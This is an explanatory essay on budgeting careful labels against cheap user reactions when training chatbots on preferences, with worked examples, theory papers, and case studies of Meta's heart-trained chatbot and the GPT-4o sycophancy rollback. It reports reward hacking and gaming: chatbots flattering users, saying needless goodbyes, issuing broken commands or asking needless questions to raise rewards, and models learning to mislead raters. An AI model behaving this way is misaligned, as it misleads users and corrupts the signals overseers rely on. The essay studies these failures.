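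Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and can afford 200 careful labels. In 8,000 pairs, one answer is clearly better, and the reward model is 98% confident in its choice and right 98% of the time. Another 1,500 pairs are near-ties, where the model's confidence is close to 50%. In the remaining 500, one answer flatters the user and contains a mistake. Reactions overwhelmingly favour that answer, so the model scores it higher with 98% confidence, but a careful judge would always choose the other.

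The table compares three ways of choosing the 200 pairs. The last two columns cover only pairs on which the model is 98% confident.

| Pairs sent for careful labels | Near-ties | Flattering pairs | Errors expected if 98% were accurate | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 least certain | 200 | 0 | None checked | None checked |
| 100 least certain, 100 random | about 115 | 5 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
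| 200 random | 30 | 10 | 3.4 | 13.2 |

Uncertainty sampling finds none of the flattering pairs. If the developer repeats it with another 200 labels, it will pick near-ties again, and there are enough near-ties for seven full rounds.

The random audit finds about four times as many errors as the model's confidence implies, and ten of the thirteen errors involve flattery. The mixed plan finds fewer errors but still enough to reveal the problem, and it keeps more than half of the labels on near-ties. Even 60 random labels would have a 95% chance of including at least one flattering pair.

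Some rules would catch a milder bias towards flattery, but others could miss it. If only 60% of reactions favoured flattery, the model's predicted margin would be small, and a rule that selects pairs with small margins would send many of them for review. A rule based on disagreement between several reward models could still miss them because, with enough data, all the models would learn the same 60% from the same reactions.

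Choosing pairs by the gap between the reward model's margin and the policy's could make matters worse. If the reward model strongly favours flattery and the policy does not yet flatter, pairs that contrast a flattering response with a plain one would have a large gap and so look especially valuable for training.

The benchmark results show that reward models can fail in this way. When the worse answer had the better style, the two lowest-scoring models in the Skywork table picked the better answer less than half the time. The scores don't show how confident the models were, but their agreement with a recorded preference would not be a safe reason for a developer to skip review.

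The second stage of Skywork's own procedure skips relabelling on that basis whenever confidence is above 50%. Using a reward model trained only on verified pairs provides some protection, and Liu and colleagues also had people review random samples of the results. The reviewers agreed with 86% of the preferences the procedure kept and 92% of those it reversed. With the team's two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. However, these averages would change little even if the procedure mislabelled every pair containing a kind of answer that appears in only 1% of pairs.

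*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines a small check of this kind with a method that uses a reward model to choose which pairs people label. A language model labels every pair, and the reward model is trained on those labels. People then relabel the pairs where the reward model's scores contradict or only weakly support the language model's choice. On two datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Before relabelling, people also check a sample of pairs where the reward model's scores strongly support the language model's choice. This check would show if the labels were broadly out of line with what users want, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten labels, which would probably miss an error affecting 5% of the pairs.

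Random audits are also inefficient at finding rare errors. If flattering mistakes occurred in one pair in a thousand, 200 random labels would have an 18% chance of including one, and the developer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A developer who already suspects flattery can sample pairs with flattering answers more often, while still giving every other pair some chance of review.

Once an audit has found an error, a developer can follow it up with the first stage of Skywork's procedure, which finds pairs similar to those the model ranked wrongly, however confident the model was. In the example, the ten flattering pairs from the random audit could lead to as many as 80 similar ones. Liu and colleagues sent such pairs to language models, but a developer could send them to people and use the verdicts to learn where reactions mislead. This works only if the verified set contains the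 error. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so their verified set may have been less useful for finding errors in personal advice.

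## Two guarantees for cheap labels that are wrong in a pattern

Once an audit has shown that reactions favour flattering mistakes, a developer can train a model to predict where else reactions will be wrong, and buy considered judgments only for those items. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, proved that a careful version of this plan can reach any accuracy that expensive labels alone could reach. It saves money only if the items themselves show where the cheap labels are likely to be wrong. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, replace this condition with the assumption that the cheap labels' total deviation from an ideal labeller stays below some limit. Neither paper includes experiments, so a developer has to judge which assumption fits the errors in their own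 labels.

### Predicting where the labellers differ

In Zhang and Chaudhuri's example, a physician or a medical resident can label a medical image. The aim is to train a classifier that agrees with the physician, using as few of the physician's labels as possible.

Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm builds on a kind of active learning that keeps a set of candidate classifiers. If all the remaining candidates give an image the same label, the algorithm accepts that label without asking anyone. The other images are contested, and ordinary active learning would send them all to the physician. Zhang and Chaudhuri add a *difference classifier*, which predicts from the image whether the resident's label will differ from the physician's. The algorithm sends a contested image to the physician if the difference classifier predicts a difference, and to the resident otherwise.

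The algorithm works in rounds. At the start of each round, both people label a random sample of contested images, and the algorithm trains a new difference classifier on their labels. It then collects labels for the main task, drops the candidates that do badly, and halves the error allowed in the next round. Training the difference classifier only on contested images saves money, because if they make up a tenth of all images, the classifier needs about a tenth as many double-labelled examples.

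A false alarm by the difference classifier wastes one physician's label. A missed difference is more serious because it puts a wrong label into the training data. If the misses follow a pattern, the main classifier will learn that pattern. The algorithm therefore caps the share of missed differences and, within that cap, flags as few images as possible. The cap gets tighter as the tolerated error falls.

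### One recognisable class of errors

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chatbot answers and wants to know which ones would pass a careful check. In 1,000 of them, the chatbot agrees with something the user has said. Reactions are wrong for 400 of these and right for all the other answers. A reaction costs 1 unit and a considered judgment costs 100.

The developer first buys both labels for 500 random answers. On average, 50 of these are agreeing answers, and the two labels differ on 20 of those. A difference classifier trained only to minimise mistakes would predict no difference anywhere, because that is right 60% of the time even for agreeing answers. The developer would then buy no more considered judgments, leaving about 380 wrong labels in the data. With the cap on missed differences, the classifier has to flag the agreeing answers. The developer buys another 950 considered judgments, and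 every label is then right. The total cost is about 154,000 units, compared with 1,000,000 for considered judgments of all the answers.

If the same 400 errors were scattered at random, nothing in an answer would show whether its reaction was wrong. The difference classifier would have to flag three quarters of the answers to miss no more than a quarter of the errors, and the cost would rise to about 765,000 units. The method therefore suits systematic disagreement but works poorly with noise, as Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge.

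The savings also disappear if the weak labeller is always wrong, because the algorithm then sends every contested item to the strong labeller. A developer who noticed this could reverse the weak labels, but the algorithm can't, because its difference classifier only decides which labeller to use. A teacher that receives the reaction as an input, as in learning with privileged information, could learn to reverse it.

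### The guarantee in symbols

Let ν be the error of the best classifier in the chosen family, measured against strong labels, and ε the extra error that the developer will accept. If the family of difference classifiers includes one that misses few enough differences, then with high probability

error of the trained classifier ≤ ν + ε

This condition is easy to meet, since a difference classifier that flags everything misses nothing. To save labels, there must also be one that flags only a small part of the contested items. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of strong labels is at most

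d × A × (ν²/ε² + 1) + d′ × θ × (ν/ε + 1)

d and d′ measure how flexible the main classifier and the difference classifier are. For linear classifiers, each is roughly the number of features. θ is the ratio of the share of contested items to the error of the remaining candidates, and A is a similar ratio based mainly on the contested items that the difference classifier flags. With strong labels alone, the number needed would be d × θ × (ν²/ε² + 1). The saving therefore comes from A being smaller than θ, and the second term is the number of strong labels needed to learn where the labellers differ.

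Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the case of linear classifiers with evenly spread data. The table applies their formulas to 100 features and a best possible error of 1%. Each figure is the number of strong labels needed, relative to the number needed when using strong labels alone. Because the formulas omit constants, the figures show only how the savings change.

| Extra error accepted | 1% of all items flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
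|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 110% | 150% | 200% |
| 0.1 points | 21% | 61% | 111% |
| 0.01 points | 11% | 51% | 101% |

For a rough classifier, learning where the labellers differ uses more of the budget than it saves. In the last column, even a weak labeller who is reliable on 90% of items may not help, because only about 10% of items are contested in this example and the unreliable labels could cover all of them. If the resident is wrong mainly on borderline images, the savings come in the early rounds and disappear later, when only borderline images are still contested. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to ordinary active learning at that point.

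The omitted constants are very large. If 20% of items are contested, the tolerated error is 5 points and the difference classifier is as simple as possible, the formula for a single round requires nearly six million items with both labels. The theorem is good evidence that a cap on missed differences is the right design, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

### Guarantees that don't need a visible pattern

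*Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) replaces the difference classifier with random checks. Its algorithm sends contested items to the strong labeller with known probabilities and corrects the weak labels by the same inverse weighting as Christiano's chain. If weak labels were wrong at random on 4% of items and the developer knew this, about one twenty-fifth as many strong labels would give the same accuracy. In practice, the algorithm has to use some strong labels to measure the error rate. It repeats this check regularly and stops using the weak labels if they don't help, so even a thoroughly misleading weak labeller raises the labelling cost by at most a constant factor. The analysis assumes that the weak labeller's error rate varies little among the contested items.

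*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a guarantee about the finished dataset that needs no assumption about the errors in the cheap labels. The developer chooses a tolerated share of wrong labels, say 5%, and ranks the items by how uncertain the cheap source is about each. Experts label a random sample. The developer uses this sample to estimate, cautiously, what share of the dataset's labels would be wrong if the cheap labels were kept for all items below a given level of uncertainty. The developer keeps the cheap labels up to the level where that estimate reaches 5%, and experts label the rest.

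The guarantee still holds when the cheap source is confidently biased, but the savings may be small. Suppose the source is wrong on 8% of items, all of them flattering, and is most certain about those items. Accepting its labels for the most certain 5% of items then uses up the 5% error limit, so experts have to label the other 95%. Candès and colleagues recommend using expert labels to adjust the uncertainty scores separately for different groups of items. If flattering answers formed one of the groups, their uncertainty would rise, and experts would have to label little more than 3% of the items, plus the random sample. A developer therefore has to recognise the pattern to save much money, though not to keep errors within the limit.

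### A limit on total deviation

Shi and colleagues studied a policy that keeps learning while it collects comparisons. In each of K episodes, the policy produces an output, and M sources each judge whether it is better than the output of a fixed reference policy. For a chatbot, an episode could be one prompt, the reference policy could be the old version, and the sources could be a hundred users or raters.

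*Regret* measures how much the policy loses while it learns. In each episode, it is the difference between the best possible policy's chance of beating the reference and the current policy's chance, as judged by an ideal labeller. If the best policy would win 70% of the time and the current one wins 65%, the episode adds 0.05. The total deviation ω limits how wrong each source can be over all the episodes:

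sum over episodes of |source's chance of preferring the new output − ideal labeller's chance| ≤ ω

If the algorithm doesn't also have to learn how its environment behaves, the regret is at most of the order of

√(K/M) + ω

The first term comes from noise and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from the sources' deviation, which remains if they all deviate in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If raters share stressful working conditions, those conditions may affect their judgments in similar ways, and the effect may remain after aggregation.

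With K = 10,000 episodes and M = 100 sources, the noise term is about 10, leaving out constants. If ω is 50, deviation accounts for most of the total of 60. Increasing the number of sources to 10,000 would multiply the labelling cost by a hundred but lower the total only to 51. Even with four sources, the noise term is only 50, the same as the deviation term. Yet a deviation of 50 is tiny, averaging half a percentage point per comparison.

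No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω, which matches their upper bound apart from logarithms and factors for the complexity of the model. To see why ω is unavoidable, suppose one version of a chatbot would beat the reference in 50.5% of comparisons and another in 50%, but every source answers at random. Each source deviates by at most half a percentage point per comparison, or 50 in total. The labels contain no information about which version is better, so on average the learner uses the worse version half the time, for a regret of 5,000 × 0.005 = 25.

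Regret can be far higher if an algorithm ignores the deviation, pooling all the labels and treating their errors as pure noise. It can then be of the order of ω√K, or 5,000 in this example, because the algorithm places too much confidence in a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons about which the earlier data provides little information, since a biased label would have the most influence there. The idea comes from research on corrupted rewards, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) mentions fraudulent clicks on advertisements as an application.

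Their algorithm gives all M labels on a comparison equal weight, so one expert among 99 hurried users has 1% of the influence. It therefore can't help decide which comparisons should go to an expert. But the bounds do allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of label. If a considered judgment costs 100 times as much as a reaction, a budget of 1,000,000 units buys either one judgment or 100 reactions for each of 10,000 comparisons. If the considered judgments have no deviation, their bound is √10,000 = 100, while the bound for reactions is 10 + ω. Reactions are then better value if ω is below 90, an average deviation of 0.9 points. The omitted constants make this figure rough, but it is close to the half-point threshold for estimating an average with the same budget.

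In longer conversations, the algorithm also has to learn how users respond. This adds a term proportional to √K. Extra sources don't reduce this term because they all judge the same conversation.

### When a pattern uses up the budget

The deviation limit suits errors that are rare or fade over time, but a persistent bias adds to ω with every comparison. If reactions favour flattery by 10 percentage points in every comparison, ω is 1,000 after 10,000 comparisons and 10,000 after 100,000, so the bound on regret per comparison never falls below about 0.1. The average regret is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if ω grows more slowly than K.

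The limit must also hold for every policy the algorithm might try. Suppose only 5% of the first comparisons involve flattery, with the same 10-point lean. If that share stayed constant, ω would be 50. But a policy that learned to flatter in every answer would raise ω to 1,000, and the developer would have to plan for the larger figure.

The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true deviation is larger. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which is 10 in this example and allows an average deviation of only a tenth of a point. A deviation that small is hard to check. Estimating even an average preference with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take about 40,000 considered judgments if no other labels were used. Deviations in opposite directions can also go unnoticed, because they cancel out in an average but add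 up in ω.

### Flattery, length and errors that need research

For flattery, the difference classifier is the more promising approach. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took many factual questions on which the user had expressed a wrong view, and for each generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. These scores come from models, so they don't measure people's deviation directly, but errors this common would be hard to reconcile with a small ω.

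The conversation usually contains both the user's opinion and the chatbot's reply, so a model can often detect that they agree. It can flag the agreement and leave the strong labeller to decide whether the user is right. This adds some unnecessary labels but keeps missed differences rare. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement detectors are unreliable when the user only implies an opinion or the chatbot supports it by leaving things out, and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit its mistakes.

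They also conjecture that users who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the users may hold the misconceptions in their prompts. If so, a developer could reduce the deviation by having other people rate the answers, but would give up the free supply of user reactions.

Length is easier to recognise. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 171 words and wordier versions of about 477. They found the average difference between the models' internal activations for the two versions and removed that component before calculating the score. This reduced the length bias without making the models less accurate. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy, which suggests that a difference classifier for flattery would have to be more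 complex and need more double-labelled examples.

An answer's length doesn't show whether that length is justified. Several recent reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two ways of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A difference classifier should therefore take the question as input as well as the length. It could then learn that reactions overrate long answers to simple questions but not long explanations of a proof. The deviation limit is a poor fit for length because raters tend to favour longer answers in dataset after dataset, so the total deviation keeps growing.

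If the developer already suspects that length biases the cheap labels, *BA-DPO* (2026) offers a simpler correction. It adds a term to the preference model for annotators' bias towards a named attribute, then removes its average effect. The developer has to name the attribute in advance, whereas a difference classifier can discover one from items with both cheap and expensive labels.

A difference classifier that sees only the text cannot recognise errors that take research to find, such as the false product claims in the simulated shop. To catch an answer based on a repealed workplace policy, it would have to flag every answer about workplace policies. Access to current documents could make the error recognisable, but someone would have to supply the documents and keep them up to date.

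A limit on total deviation could still hold for these errors if they are rare. If one comparison in a thousand depends on a hidden error, and reactions deviate by 50 points on each of those, ω is only 5 after 10,000 comparisons. But the developer can't confirm from reactions that the errors are rare, and training can make them more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people made more mistakes in judging a model's answers after the model was trained on human preferences. So the developer still needs random audits of the current policy's answers, with enough time for auditors to research them.

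## Meta's chatbot trained on Love reactions

In 2025 Meta tested on its own users what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to earn quick reactions. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Hearts were the cheap labels, and annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety were the expensive ones. These judgments take more care than a heart, but they don't come from people who have followed the chatbot's advice.

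### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users leave Love reactions on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta AI handles enough messages for this to be sufficient. To test the link with satisfaction, the researchers checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for differences such as how many prompts they sent on that first day. A Love rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

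This is a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both leave more hearts and come back more often. The link is also weak at realistic rates, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The largest increase the researchers later achieved was about 0.03 points. Even if hearts made people stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%.

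### Predicting a heart

The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and whether the reply got a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, which gave them 100,000 hearts, about as many as they would find in 100 million ordinary messages.

A missing Love reaction is weak evidence of a reply's quality, since most people never react even to good replies. The examples also come from separate conversations, so the data doesn't include two replies to the same prompt. The second problem turned out to be small. When Han and colleagues removed one answer from each pair in a public set of paired comparisons, the resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers.

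Given one later message with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Its scores barely depend on message length. But it distinguishes poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalises justified refusals. The messages it scores highest are warm and often farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

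They also checked whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in Love reactions during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. They therefore suggest using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

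However, Meta had not optimized any of those ten models for Love reactions, so none had been pushed to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The correlation is good evidence for using P[Love] to compare such models, but it doesn't show that the score remains a good guide once a model is trained to raise it.

### Three weights and a million prompts

Training started from Meta's Llama 3 70B. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the model towards that answer, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness, safety and Love each had a separate reward model and a separate set of prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

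| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in hearts is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance.

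Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The differences in score, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If the helpfulness model is right, annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a moderate one about 52% of the time, which is a slight loss, and to an aggressive one about 56% of the time, which is noticeable. But the scores come from the same reward model that training was optimizing, and the paper reports no human ratings of the three versions.

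Training on hearts most clearly harmed the chatbot's conversations. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This happened because people tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

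Saying goodbye can't account for much of the gain in hearts, though. Per million messages, the aggressive version produced about 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline and 280 more hearts. If a goodbye earns hearts at twice the usual rate of 0.1%, the extra goodbyes added only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one said goodbye nearly three times as often as the baseline, so the two versions differ in degree.

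P[Love] still predicted roughly how many Love reactions people would leave. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the live gains. But it was wrong to assume that a reply more likely to get a Love reaction is a better reply.

### A weight in place of a budget

Viewed as an allocation problem, Meta's choice was how much weight to give cheap Love reactions, rather than how many expensive labels to buy. Han and colleagues tried two weights above zero and judged that the smaller one struck a healthy balance. They don't report buying considered judgments to find out when a Love reaction is misleading.

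A weight is a poor substitute for such labels because it scales good and bad lessons equally. Suppose P[Love] gives one extra point each to a kind reply to someone who is upset and to a needless goodbye. At a weight of 0.3 both are worth 0.3, so no weight can keep the first and remove the second. Labels that showed which of the two helped the user could do that, through Christiano's corrections or a teacher that receives both the reply and the Love reaction. Unlike α in the control variate, Meta's weight multiplies the reactions with their bias included.

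Some corrections would have cost little. Annotators could have read 500 messages containing "bye" and 500 without it, and judged whether the user had wanted the conversation to end. At the 10 to 70 cents per verdict that the Skywork team estimated for its own annotators, all 1,000 verdicts would have cost between $100 and $700. By comparison, the training run used 256 high-end processors for one to two days. A team that didn't suspect goodbyes would still have found about 28 in 1,000 random messages from the aggressive version, compared with 7 from the baseline.

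### Rewarding Love only when the answer helps

Han and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they did not test. Training would reward a reply for being likely to get a Love reaction only if the helpfulness model also gave it a high score. A goodbye would still earn credit when the user was clearly leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

A search assistant on the Chinese platform RedNote uses a similar rule. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, gave each answer basic scores, such as whether the sources support it, and further scores for how useful and readable it was. They then multiplied the two:

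reward = (geometric mean of the basic scores) × (weighted average of the other scores)

Suppose a needless goodbye scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1.0 for appeal, while a useful reply scores 0.7 and 0.5. The goodbye ranks higher if the two scores are averaged with equal weight (0.65 to 0.60), but the useful reply ranks higher if they are multiplied (0.35 to 0.30).

Compared with a weighted sum of the same scores, the multiplied reward raised the average score for handling evidence from 0.59 to 0.71 and for usability from 0.86 to 0.91. Avoidance of made-up claims also improved slightly, and basic answer quality fell by less than 0.005. These scores came from the same system that supplied the training reward, which favours any method that optimizes it well. Wu and colleagues used automated rules and language models that they had calibrated against experts, not user reactions, so their result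 supports the formula but doesn't show that it would limit the problems caused by training on Love reactions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a similar gate stopped reward hacking in another model by making rewards for its behaviour depend on correct answers. It also reports that the gate fails if the model is almost never right, because the model then receives almost none of the other rewards. Meta's chatbot would probably avoid that problem, since most of its answers are presumably of some use. A bigger risk is that the helpfulness model also favours flattery, as public reward models often did in Shapira and colleagues' tests. A flattering but wrong answer could then pass the gate and receive the Love reward too.

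### Are annotators any closer to the target?

The fall in helpfulness counts against Love reactions only if annotators are the better guide, which Han and colleagues dispute. They argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgments may not match what everyday users want. On this view, annotators' judgments are a proxy for users' preferences. Han and colleagues describe Love reactions as practical proxies too, and do not claim that they measure satisfaction directly.

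*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, makes the argument more fully. Annotators judge isolated prompts that they didn't write and whose answers they don't need, while users have goals, know their own circumstances and can change their minds. User feedback also grows as people use the product more, whereas annotation grows only with the labelling budget.

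The argument is right that it matters whose judgment a label records, but it also matters how much thought went into that judgment. A heart comes from the user after a second's thought, while an annotator's comparison takes longer but comes from somebody else. Meta's experiment has no judgments from users who had checked the answer or lived with the result. If an annotator dislikes a reply that a user gave a heart, only a judgment of that kind could show which label was more accurate.

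Jin and colleagues use what people write next, such as a request for more detail, instead of hearts. In a follow-up, the user says what was wrong, which a heart doesn't show. In a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in light of the follow-up, then train it to prefer the rewrite. But the follow-ups weren't enough on their own. They found it essential to discard rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer.

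Other evidence on written feedback is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of the feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on real conversations without any annotated preference pairs, and they matched or beat conventional reward models on benchmarks, including tests of correctness. The WildReward models had at most 8 billion parameters but beat some models with 70 billion.

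### Other systems trained on live signals

Meta later gave reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' preferences. The team also trained models to predict five user signals, including hearts, but kept only two of them, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. The team used these two only to help rank candidate answers for the training data, and did not optimize them directly with reinforcement learning.

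The reasons Nie and colleagues give match what happened with hearts. Users react to final answers but rarely to clarifying questions, so the predictors favour long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The team links this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The predictors also respond to the topic, or to how happy the user already was, instead of the quality of the latest reply.

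Careful labels didn't prevent over-optimization. In version 12, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In a live test, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, but they used them 2.9% less. The team now treats anything above 65% as a warning. Its final check is a week-long experiment with real users, which is expensive and measures a whole model instead of a single answer. That experiment measures engagement, and the annotators also ranked answers by how engaging they were, so a developer who wanted accurate advice would have to change both criteria.

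Some signals are easier to interpret because of how the developer collects them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on clicks. They compared ads that the same advertiser had run with different wording, so the picture and the intended audience couldn't explain the difference in clicks. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the model raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with a model trained to imitate good ads. This design helps separate the effect of the wording from that of its context, which is hard to do with Love reactions. It doesn't make clicks a better measure of purchases, which the researchers acknowledge are the real goal but found too rare to train on.

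Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, trained a model mostly without clicks. It suggests follow-up questions in an Alibaba shopping assistant, where a suggestion can attract clicks even if the assistant can't answer it. After starting the model on clicked examples, they used a language model to score each suggestion for whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factual and whether it added information, and trained on the product of the three scores. Use of the assistant rose by 6.81% and orders by 8.47% compared with an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that training on quality scores can raise engagement, but the study didn't test a version trained to maximise clicks, so it doesn't show that quality scores work better.

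*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) takes the opposite view for a video recommender. It argues that live user signals reflect real preferences, and so carry less risk of reward hacking than a learned reward model. In live tests, training directly on the signals increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. Removing the reward model removes its prediction errors, but it would not have helped with the Meta chatbot's goodbyes, because users really did leave more hearts on them.

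Programming tools have a better free signal, the code people keep. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) waited until a programmer at the Chinese company Tencent had finished with a passage of code, then trained the model to suggest the finished version. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Finished code reflects more thought than a click because the programmer is responsible for making it work, but it can still contain unnoticed mistakes. Accepting a suggestion is itself a quick reaction, so the gain doesn't show whether the final code got better.

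The coding company Cursor updates its Composer model from users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But the team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later the model began asking needless clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward when monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask too few questions, because hearts came at the end of a conversation. In both cases, the number of questions the model asked depended more on the timing and scope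 of the signal than on what users thought about questions.

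## The ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up data

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback came in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Before the release, some experienced staff had thought the new version felt slightly off, but ordinary users had liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' preference. OpenAI has not published a controlled comparison like Meta's for this update.

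### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

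*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG, which dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had the problem, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in sycophancy.

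### How several changes can tip the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a combination of rewards for things such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Besides the thumbs reward, the April update included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what this reward measured.

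OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29 and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so the separate reward, rather than the data, may have been new in April.

A made-up example shows how changes that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a plain answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score. The starting model produces the two answers equally often, and λ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1 as in the earlier example.

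| Changes included | Plain answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | below 0.01% |
| One | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| Three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find almost no flattery. OpenAI has not published its weights, and the real changes may not have been equal or additive. Still, a developer has to test the combined model for flattery even if each change has passed on its own.

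### What the tests could detect

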